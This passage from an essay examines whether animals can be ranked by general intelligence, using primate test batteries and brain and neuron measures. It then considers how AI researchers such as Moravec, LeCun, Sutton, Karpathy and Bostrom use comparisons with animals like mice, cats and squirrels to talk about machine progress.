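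This figure isn't a share of variance, so it can't be compared with the 52 per cent in the five-test example. It also somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because Deaner and colleagues estimated the abilities from the same comparisons. Still, it is a serious answer to Macphail's worry about contextual variables, because a contextual variable would have to favour the same genera on many different problems to produce this result. Poor eyesight might explain lemurs' trouble with strings, but macaques see about as well as great apes and still usually did worse. Clumsy hands are also an unlikely explanation on many of the tasks, because nearly all the animals first learned to uncover the food and differed only when the problem became harder.

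In at least one exception, macaques beat chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, but the objects in that procedure were inside clear plastic bins, which later work showed to be very distracting for some species.

The ranking is much coarser than a ladder. Great apes did significantly better than every other group. Below them, gibbons and Old World monkeys, such as macaques and baboons, performed about equally well. Old World monkeys did better than lemurs and their relatives, but not significantly so after a correction for the number of comparisons. The main gap is therefore between great apes and the other groups, whereas the main gap in the A-not-B data separated monkeys and apes from everything else.

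Some of the rankings depend on very few animals. One memory comparison included only one orangutan, one gorilla, one chimpanzee and one gibbon. Deaner and colleagues reran the analysis so that no animal counted twice, and the model then matched 88.6 per cent of comparisons, so a few exceptional animals don't explain the result. They also left out procedures on which the genera did not differ, so the analysis shows that differences between primates tend to go in the same direction, but not how often primates differ.

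The match of 84.7 per cent is well above the 64.5 per cent for individual tamarins. Banerjee and colleagues take this to suggest that primate genera differ more in general ability than individual tamarins do. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because genus averages are less noisy than one monkey's scores.

### Counting clever behaviour

Simon Reader and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2011 without giving any tests. According to Burkart and colleagues, Reader's team counted published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in these five measures, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between them.

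This factor also correlated with the general ability that Deaner and colleagues had estimated from laboratory tests. That agreement may be the best evidence that primates can be ranked, because hunger during a test or a badly designed puzzle can't easily distort a count of what animals do in the wild.

One problem with counts is that people watch some species much more than others. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, the genera of chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of primate tool use, and remain far above the average even after a correction for research effort. A correlation across dozens of species can therefore depend heavily on a few of them. The categories also overlap, since a chimpanzee that invents a way to fish for termites with a stick is innovating, using a tool and extracting food.

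Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, found a factor that explained almost 62 per cent of the variance. They used much of the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. They also reported that the behaviours with the highest loadings differed most between species and seemed to have evolved fastest, which would make sense if natural selection had acted mainly on general ability.

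Researchers who test individuals from several species together have had less success finding a general factor. One study of 23 great apes from four species and another of 99 animals from seven primate species both failed to find one. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisy and that the species were too similar for differences in general ability to stand out.

Noise and small samples probably hide some general factors. But if researchers count every general factor they find as evidence and attribute every failure to find one to a small sample, no result could count against a general factor. Macphail's null hypothesis had the same weakness in reverse.

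### What else could produce a general factor

A general factor could reflect quick associative learning rather than general intelligence. Many animal tests reward the animal for learning which choice brings food, so an animal that forms associations quickly will do well on all of them. Van Horik et al. and Soravia et al. both raise this possibility. This would still be a real difference between animals, but a narrower one than most people mean by intelligence. The mice that reasoned by exclusion are some evidence that more than associative learning is involved, at least in mice.

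Motivation is a simpler explanation. A hungry or bold animal may do better on every test that offers food. The mouse researchers checked for this in detail. But the pigeons did all their tasks in the same kind of box for the same kind of food, and Flaim and Blaisdell accept that this could have made the birds' scores look more alike.

Deaner and colleagues also raise the possibility that great apes have several separate abilities that evolved together, each of which helps with a few kinds of problem. This would produce the same ranking without a single ability behind it. They suggest checking whether the same individuals do well on all tasks. The tamarin study did this, and its small loadings give only modest support to the idea of a single ability.

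The choice of tests may matter even more than the statistics. Deaner and colleagues used only nonsocial problems that primates solve by sight. They thought lemurs might do better with smells, but had no data on this. If all the tests suit one kind of animal, a general factor may partly measure how much each species resembles that animal.

Publication bias could also exaggerate the evidence, because researchers who find a general factor in a new species may be more likely to publish than those who find only a few weak correlations. Some null results have appeared, on mice, apes and pheasants, but it is hard to know how many remain unpublished.

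In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual method, reducing many scores to one or two components, can give spurious results when misapplied. In a case study of related animals, they kept the abilities separate and found genetic links between them that a combined score would have hidden. Some general factors may still be real, but researchers should look at the individual correlations before reporting a single percentage, as the pigeon study shows.

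### How far a primate ranking reaches

The primate evidence supports a modest version of the ranking claim. If a chimpanzee and a lemur face a new visual puzzle with a food reward, the chimpanzee will probably do better. The evidence doesn't show that the chimpanzee will win every time, or that it can do everything a lemur can. It also doesn't reliably show how far apart the genera are, because Deaner and colleagues worked from ranks and the statistical model had to assume a scale. They say their results are no reason to bring back the scale of nature.

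This ranking doesn't include crows, because no crow was tested with any of the 30 procedures. Counts of innovation and tool use do correlate across bird species, and *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) treats this as a sign of general abilities in birds as well as primates. But separate rankings for birds and primates can't be combined into one until some birds and primates take the same tests.

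To connect the rankings of birds and primates, researchers would have to give many of both the same kinds of problem, adapted for beaks and hands. They could then test whether general ability alone predicted the order. Results from the eight ravens that took the primate battery suggest that it might not, since their clearest weakness was on spatial tasks. If that weakness is real, the model would have to include a spatial disadvantage for ravens as well as general ability. Octopuses have taken even fewer of the same tests, so they are even harder to place in a shared ranking.

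The primate data don't include mice or cats, so they can't show that cats belong above mice. The mouse studies can't show this either, because a factor that ranks individual mice against each other doesn't rank mice against other species.

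## Does brain size give a common measure for animals and machines?

A physical measure of the brain might make up for the shortage of shared tests. If ability rose reliably with brain size or the number of neurons, researchers could place any animal on one scale without testing it. They could perhaps place a computer on the same scale by counting its operations per second.

### Brain size and body size

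The simplest measure is whole-brain size, which also best predicted scores in the 2014 study of the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. But elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that these animals use more of their brain tissue to run their bodies.

Dividing brain weight by body weight overcorrects, because the ratio favours small animals. A mouse's ratio is similar to a human's. The psychologist Harry Jerison instead compared an animal's brain with the brain we would expect in a typical mammal of the same weight. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

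EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. The power of two thirds means that a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain only four times as heavy. For a 65-kilogram person, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. If the person's brain weighs 1,350 grams, the EQ is 1,350 / 194, or about 7.

If the same person gains 20 kilograms, their EQ falls to 5.8, though their brain has not changed. Something similar can happen in evolution. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that brain size in carnivores lags behind changes in body size, so a species that has recently grown larger may have a low EQ for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Researchers have found no such lag in primates.

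The same EQ also represents very different amounts of extra tissue in small and large brains. At an EQ of 2, an animal with an expected brain mass of 5 grams has 5 extra grams, and an animal with an expected mass of 500 grams has 500 extra. If the extra tissue is what matters, the larger animal has a hundred times as much.

Deaner and colleagues ranked primate genera by general ability in 2006 and compared that ranking with measures of brain size a year later. Overall brain size predicted ability better than EQ did. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* notes that Deaner's group found this so counterintuitive that they put it in their title. Later work on primates mostly supports the result. The review *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* finds that the best predictors are absolute brain size and the size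 of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

Body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*. Ranking primates by brain size is therefore close to ranking them by weight. Other traits that go with a large body, such as a long life, might also seem to predict test scores.

Macaques and baboons are exceptions, since they did about as well as apes on the Primate Cognition Test Battery despite having much smaller brains.

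### Counting neurons

Crows and parrots do far better than their brain size would suggest, possibly because their neurons are small and tightly packed. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. They used isotropic fractionation, which involves turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counting the neuron nuclei in small samples, and scaling up to the whole brain. *Bird brains* reports that these birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

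A chimpanzee's brain is 26 times as large as a raven's. Even if ravens pack in neurons twice as densely, a chimpanzee still has about 13 times as many, yet the two species did equally well on the cylinder task.

It also matters where the neurons are. The pallium is the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, and the cerebellum helps to control movement. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the 2016 data to give the ratio of neurons in the pallium to neurons in the cerebellum as 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. If a parrot and a mammal had the same number of neurons in these two regions combined, about 62 per cent of the parrot's would be in the pallium, compared with about 21 per cent of the mammal's. A count for the whole brain would not show this threefold difference.

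Counting only the neurons in the pallium or cortex seems more promising. A survey cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition* found that birds with more neurons in the pallium tend to invent more new behaviours. But this measure has exceptions too. In 2014, researchers found that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex than any other mammal examined, including humans.

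The order breaks down for each measure:

| Measure | Order by the measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Elephants and whales above humans | Nobody has shown that they are more capable than humans |
| Brain size | Apes above macaques and baboons | Similar scores on the primate battery |
| EQ | Capuchin monkeys above gorillas | Gorillas show greater cognitive ability |
| Neurons in the neocortex | Pilot whales above humans | Nobody has shown that they are more capable than humans |
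| Neurons in the pallium | Parrots and crows about equal | Crows scored far higher on the cylinder task |

Some of these exceptions may come from poor tests. The parrots, for example, may have touched the cylinder out of curiosity. But a researcher who uses the neuron count to correct a test result is relying on a measure that other researchers chose because of test results. A physical measure can't settle disputes about which animal is more intelligent if its accuracy depends on how those disputes turn out.

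### Moravec's robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, extended the animal scale to computers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. The calculation has three steps:

1. The retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
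2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina. Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume, and got an answer ten times smaller. The choice between brain size and neuron count is therefore as much of a problem for machines as it is for animals.

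Moravec expected robots to pass through four stages that loosely retraced the evolution of animal minds. The dates below come from *The Universal Robot* (1991), and the computing power from the article of 2000:

| Stage | Date | Computing power | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Run fixed programs for simple chores |
| Small mammal | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learn from success and failure |
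| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse tasks in a simulation before acting |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | Reason |

In 1991 Moravec thought that a billion computations a second, or about 1,000 MIPS, would give a robot the brainpower of a reptile. High-end personal computers reached that speed roughly on time, by about 2000, but by then he had raised his estimate of what a brain can do and compared that speed to a guppy's brainpower.

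Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. In *Scientific American* in 1999, he still expected lizard-like robots that could vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish by 2010. *Robots, After All* (2003) delayed the lizard-like robots to perhaps 2020 and put mouse-like robots up to 30 years away. It also raised the estimated computing power needed to 10,000 MIPS for a lizard-like robot and 300,000 MIPS for a mouse-like one. Robots that could do almost any simple chore had still not arrived by 2020.

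A lack of raw computing power no longer holds robots back. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, about 4,000 times Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec always meant cheap computers rather than supercomputers, though, and his human stage isn't due yet.

The animal names also matched brain size only loosely. By Moravec's conversion, a gram of brain equals about 50,000 MIPS, so his mouse-like robot of 2000 had enough computing power to match two grams of brain. A mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram. He seems to have chosen the name mainly for how the robot would learn.

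Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows how little computing power alone predicts about a machine's abilities. Moravec estimated that its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, which would place it a little below a monkey in computing power. It played chess better than almost any human but could not do physical tasks that monkeys can, such as peeling a banana.

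This wouldn't have surprised Moravec. He had noticed that it is easier to make machines reason than to make them see and move, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox, and he expected other researchers to perfect reasoning programs while robots were still progressing through the animal stages. His ladder was a plan for robots, and he never claimed that every machine had to go through the same stages.

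He also said it would count against his view if robots had enough computing power to match an animal's brain but still could not do what the animal does. Researchers would then have to work out what brains have that computers lack. The delays so far don't show that there is such a difference, because the right programs may just be hard to find.

### IBM's cat and Fugaku's mouse

Other researchers have tried to match animals neuron by neuron. In November 2009 a team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and was the latest in a series named after animals. The table gives the figures from Modha (2009), along with those for a later simulation on Fugaku:

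| Date | Name | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40% of a mouse | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 |
| 2007 | Rat | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 |
| March 2009 | 1% of a human | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| November 2009 | Cat | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| 2025 (Fugaku) | Mouse | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | About 32 |

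In IBM's cat-scale model, each neuron added up its inputs and fired when they were strong enough. The synapses, or connections between neurons, grew stronger or weaker with use. The team connected the neurons according to statistics from real cat cortex, then stimulated the model with a pattern shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread, much as it does in experiments on real brains. The model did not learn to recognise the logo, and Modha acknowledged that it did not behave like a cat. It had no body, and the team had not yet divided the cortex into areas for jobs such as vision and movement.

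Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland called Blue Brain, wrote to IBM calling the announcement a scam and the model "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", as Burt (2009) reported in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. His main scientific objection was that IBM had used "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single point. Real neurons have branches, and their responses are affected by many kinds of ion channel (tiny gates that control the cell's electrical signals).

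Modha had been fairly careful. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected journalists who called the simulation a cat brain, insisting that it was only "cat-scale". It won a prize for high-performance computing, and running such a large model efficiently was a real achievement. But naming it after a cat encouraged the misunderstanding.

The size of IBM's "cat-scale" model relative to a human cortex depends on whether you count synapses or neurons. IBM described it as about 4.5 per cent of a human cortex, which is roughly right for synapses, but the neuron counts in IBM's own series put it at about 8 per cent.

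The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram's objection also threatened Markram's own project, Blue Brain. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Seung grants that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but complains that the project had no clear criterion for success. Blue Brain also connected its neurons largely at random, because nobody had a full map of the connections in a mammal's cortex. More detailed neurons won't produce a cat's behaviour if the connections between them are wrong.

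The Fugaku simulation of 2025 comes much closer to the detail that Markram wanted. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*, the simulation covers the whole mouse cortex, divided into 86 connected regions, and represents each neuron as a branching tree of many compartments. The researchers built it from measurements of real cells and connections, and they want to use it to study problems such as how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks of neurons. The simulation takes about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

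The 2025 mouse model is far more detailed than the 2009 cat model, even though a mouse sits lower on the animal ladder. The animal names are not a consistent measure of size either. IBM's 8 million neurons were counted as 40 per cent of a mouse's cortex, whereas Fugaku's 10 million or so are counted as all of it.

The number of operations needed to match a mouse also depends on what has to be matched. Moravec's conversion allows about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, because he wanted an efficient program that does the same job as a large group of neurons. The Fugaku simulation performed at most about 1.3 trillion operations per neuron for every second of activity, roughly a billion times as many. This upper limit assumes that it used the machine's full speed, which programs rarely do.

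### From hardware to behaviour

The Fugaku model simulates a cortex at rest. It doesn't include the rest of the brain or a body, so it couldn't run a maze or hide from a cat even with more neurons.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a neuron count leaves out. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers had already mapped their connections when Seung wrote about it, but nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. Researchers lacked good models of the individual neurons, and the map didn't show which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it.

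A simpler example is a cat under anaesthetic, which has as many neurons as it had when awake but can't chase anything.

Hardware comparisons still have some use in forecasting. A mouse's brain shows that a certain amount of hardware, properly organised, is enough for everything a mouse does. This is the best argument for Moravec's approach, since it suggests that a computer of similar power could do the same with the right program. But it doesn't help predict when someone will find that program, and a machine might match a mouse's abilities with much more hardware or much less. "Mouse-scale" therefore describes a machine's size or computing power, and researchers have to test separately whether the machine can do what a mouse does.

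## What do AI researchers mean by "cat-level" or "mouse-level"?

AI researchers today usually call a machine "cat-level" if it can do certain things a cat can do, whatever its hardware. They disagree about which of these abilities matter and whether a machine has to master them before it can match a human. Some use the comparison to argue that human-level AI is far away, and others to argue that AI could overtake humans very quickly.

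### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has been comparing AI with cats for years. In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview from 2022 or 2023, he said that machines didn't yet have as much common sense as a cat. By late 2023, according to OODA Loop, he was predicting that "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI would arrive years before human-level AI. Global Advisors' *Quote* (2025) quotes him as saying that we "will have to reach" cat-level and dog-level AI first.

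In *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), LeCun says a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent, all better than the largest language models of the time. His slides from that March (LeCun, 2024) add the ability to learn from very little practice, with the examples that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go. Both examples are human, and the cat appears only as a planner. "Cat-level" is therefore shorthand for some abilities that LeCun thinks cats and people share, and it doesn't cover everything a cat does.

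LeCun has also used the cat to argue that fears about AI are premature. When a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than humans, LeCun replied in May 2024 that we first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*).

His position had barely changed by July 2026, although language models had improved enormously. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said in Paris that AI still could not provide Level 5 self-driving cars, domestic robots, or a machine that can do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat can do. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could, so the driverless taxis that already work in some cities don't qualify.

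LeCun doesn't seem to believe in a single scale of intelligence, even though "smarter than a house cat" sounds like a ranking. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that human intelligence is very specialised and points out that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. He defines human-level AI as having all the capabilities of humans. If people can do everything on his list for cats, then human-level AI must be able to do it too, so the comparison means that human-level abilities include a handful of cat abilities.

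This definition alone doesn't imply that cat-level AI will come before human-level AI. A machine could master law and mathematics first and the physical world last, in which case it would reach both levels at the same time. To predict that cat-level AI will come years earlier, LeCun has to assume that machines will still lack some human abilities once they understand the physical world. He thinks the physical abilities matter for the rest because, in his view, people reason by predicting the results of their actions, and language models lack the mechanism for that.

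### What a world model would add

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build this machinery, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the kind of intelligence found in both animals and humans.

The main component is a world model. As LeCun defines it in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), a world model takes the current state of the world and an action you imagine taking, and predicts what happens next:

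next state = *f*(current state, action)

A machine with a good *f* can plan. It starts with a goal, runs different sequences of actions through the model, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. This can work even in a situation the machine hasn't encountered before, much as a cat might work out how to get onto a new shelf.

The hard part is deciding what to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. A model that has to predict each pixel tends to produce a blurry average of the possible frames. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the average shows a faint ball on both sides, which will never happen.

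LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each scene into a simplified description, and a second network predicts the next description from the current one. Researchers train the two together so that the encoder learns to leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle falls. They also have to prevent "collapse", where the encoder gives every scene the same description, which makes the predictions always right but useless.

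This approach has had some success. According to the summary of a 2025 paper, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up objects and putting them down to match a picture of the goal. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun says that the latest versions can also flag physically impossible events in a video. But moving objects around a table is much easier than hunting a mouse across a garden, and Tech Times reports that research papers from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 showed that current models are still brittle.

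LeCun argues that video is the right data to learn from because there is so much of it. The public text on the internet totals about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child takes in about as much through the eyes by age four. If the child is awake for 11 hours a day, that is about 1.7 million bytes a second.

The comparison shows that children get plenty of data, but not that they need it. Much of what reaches the eye is repetition, as LeCun accepts, so a byte of video may be far less informative than a byte of text. Children born blind also learn that dropped objects fall, so sight isn't necessary for learning this.

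### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

Richard Sutton goes further than LeCun. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer".

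Sutton argues that intelligence consists of achieving goals by learning from experience, which squirrels do throughout their lives. Nobody shows a squirrel the correct way to move its muscles. Language models learn mostly by imitating what people have written, and their internal settings stay fixed once people start using them. On this view, the models have language but little of the intelligence that underlies it.

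Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon, so anyone who wants to explain how humans did it should study what makes us different. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. Finding, killing and safely preparing a seal takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this account but called such copying a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

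I think the two of them mean different things by "small". The toddlers tied with chimpanzees on physical problems but easily beat them on social ones, which suggests that a limited difference in learning from others might eventually have huge effects. That difference could be a small addition to the machinery and still account for most of what humans achieve. Sutton more or less grants this in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), where he says that animals differ from us only by degree but that language and culture give us big advantages.

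So Sutton claims that a human is roughly a squirrel with something added, and that the addition is small. He treats animals as an inspiration and doesn't say that engineers must build a squirrel first.

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, replied that today's researchers aren't building animals. He doubts that animals learn as much from experience as Sutton thinks. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because most of that ability evolved. It couldn't learn to run that quickly by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward.

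Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they start by training a language model to predict huge amounts of text from the internet. Karpathy calls this stage, known as pretraining, "our crappy evolution". It gives the model a useful starting point, as evolution does for the zebra, but the two starting points are very different. He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect imitation of humanity that engineers have distilled from its documents.

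In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel challenged Karpathy's comparison between pretraining and evolution. Patel argued that DNA can't hold enough information to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the objection was fair, but said that pretraining does both, because a model develops general methods for spotting and continuing patterns as it absorbs facts. He suspects that the facts sometimes hinder the model.

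Karpathy's *The space of minds* describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds, a picture that is hard to fit on a single ladder. It also argues that language models should be more uneven than animals. Evolution favours all-round competence because an animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, whereas a language model can stay in use even if it can't count the letters in "strawberry". Animals are uneven too, as the results for dogs and chimpanzees suggest, but each species has to manage everything it needs to stay alive.

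Karpathy isn't certain about any of this. He thinks further training might make language models, which he calls ghosts, more like animals. They might also stay as different from animals as planes are from birds, and engineers built jets without first building a machine that could perch like a bird.

### A Turing test for beavers

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues tried to turn the comparison with animals into a test. In Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. In their "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species has its own version, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

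The test measures how closely a machine resembles a particular animal, so a person would fail the beaver version, and so would a robot that built much better dams than beavers do. Passing the mouse version therefore doesn't put a machine above or below one that passes the beaver version. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes an even stricter test, which would also require activity inside the model to match brain activity as closely as one individual's brain activity matches another's.

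The plan Zador and colleagues suggest for passing the test again resembles a ladder. It starts with simple challenges and builds up, using worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Almost all animals move towards food and away from danger, and more complex animals add to these skills. They write that once an artificial animal can faithfully reproduce the behaviour of one species, adapting it to another, even to humans, "may be straightforward".

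This is a sequence claim, but a fairly mild one, because it recommends a route without showing that it is the only one. The main objection to the phylogenetic scale doesn't apply here. A fly is not an ancestor of a fish, but a series of exercises doesn't have to follow a line of descent, as long as the exercises get harder and reuse the same skills. It is uncertain whether these do, since a machine that learns to fly like a fly may learn very little about swimming like a fish.

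### Moravec's paradox and the time evolution took

LeCun, Sutton and Zador's group all rely on Moravec's paradox, that seeing and moving are harder to build into a machine than reasoning, though they feel easier to us. Moravec's explanation is that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made these skills so good that we use them without noticing. Zador and colleagues quote his description of abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Moravec thought it worked only because the older skills supported it.

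The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument from the timing of evolution in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago and great apes 18 million years ago. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. So 87 per cent of the history of life had passed before the first insect, and great apes have existed for the last 0.5 per cent. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around well enough to survive. He therefore wanted researchers to start with robots that behaved like simple animals.

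The time evolution took to produce something is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer, though. By that measure, the hardest step in Brooks's timetable would be the one from single cells to animals, which took about three billion years. Robot builders can skip that step because robots don't need cells.

Evolutionary history also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning and language come easily once the rest is in place. Fish, insects and mammals have all been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, yet only one lineage developed human language. Perhaps language was useful only in unusual circumstances, but it may also be a difficult step that our ancestors happened to take quickly.

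Moravec's paradox fits awkwardly with a ladder for machines, because it suggests that they should reach some of the upper rungs first. The sequence claim depends on Moravec's further idea that abstract thought needs support from the older skills. Language models challenge this idea, because they can write and reason without ever having had a body. Sutton could reply that they get this support indirectly, since all the text they are trained on comes from people who did have bodies. That may well be right, but it would still mean that a machine can reach the upper rungs without climbing the lower ones itself.

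### The same ladder, with a different warning

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky use the ladder to argue that people should worry sooner. In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom imagined AI taking many years to reach mouse level, which he described as getting around a cluttered environment as well as a mouse does. After many more years it would reach chimpanzee level, and eventually the level of a "village idiot". Moments later it would surpass the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom's ladder, like Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein, places all humans within a very short stretch.

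Suppose the line puts a mouse at 10, a chimpanzee at 90, the village idiot at 99 and Einstein at 100. A machine that gains 10 points a year takes eight years to get from mouse to chimpanzee and about five weeks to get from the village idiot to Einstein. But if each point above 99 takes five years of work, getting from the village idiot to Einstein takes five years. So even if the order and the gaps are right, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the gaps corresponding to the effort that machines require.

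These comparisons don't require a more capable mind to have every ability of a less capable one. A machine could be far ahead of Einstein at getting what it wants and still be worse than a cat at catching mice. Yudkowsky also doesn't think AI systems will resemble animals. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* describes a space of possible minds so wide that two AI designs might have very little in common. Placing minds on a single line can still be useful if the line measures only one thing, such as how effectively they achieve their goals.

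These are the claims that each use of the ladder depends on:

| Use | Ranking | Nesting | Sequence | Step from animal to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's cat | Not needed | For a few shared abilities | Yes | Takes years |
| Sutton's squirrel | Not needed | Yes | Not required | Small |
| Embodied Turing test | Not needed | For basic skills | As a recommended route | Considerably smaller than what comes before |
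| Karpathy's ghosts | No | No | No | Not a meaningful distance |
| Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's line | Yes | Not needed | Only for the overall score | Small compared with mouse to chimpanzee |

Sutton, Brooks and Zador's group think that matching animals is most of the work and that the rest is comparatively easy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reach different conclusions, but they also put most of the distance below the human range. Both sides could be right if AI takes a long time to reach animal level and then passes humans soon afterwards.

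That would be awkward for LeCun, who is one of Zador's co-authors. They write in their paper that the step from animal abilities to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller" than the work of matching animals. But in his reply to the OpenAI researcher, LeCun treats the lack of even a design for something smarter than a cat as a reason not to hurry. If the last step is small, waiting for cat-level AI before starting work on control would be waiting too long.

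## How do machines perform on tests made for animals?

Machines have matched or beaten mice and rats on several tests designed for rodents, but only in simulation. Controlling a robot's body is still much harder for them. Many of the scores are also hard to interpret, for the same reasons as in the animal experiments.

### What a fair comparison needs

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that researchers can overlook a machine's ability because the test doesn't suit the machine, or credit it with an ability it lacks because it found some other way to pass.

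Early researchers made the first mistake with dogs. Dogs did badly on the test in which a container carries food out of sight, so the researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. It later turned out that the container distracted the dogs, and they were tracking it instead of the food. Language models have a similar problem with arithmetic. They read text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 is a single token, but a long number may be split in awkward places. Models that seemed unable to add large numbers did much better once researchers reduced this problem.

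An animal or machine can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums in the 1900s but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Image-recognition networks can identify objects about as accurately as people do, but their accuracy drops sharply when someone alters the images in ways that people can't see. Voudouris and colleagues take this to show that the networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

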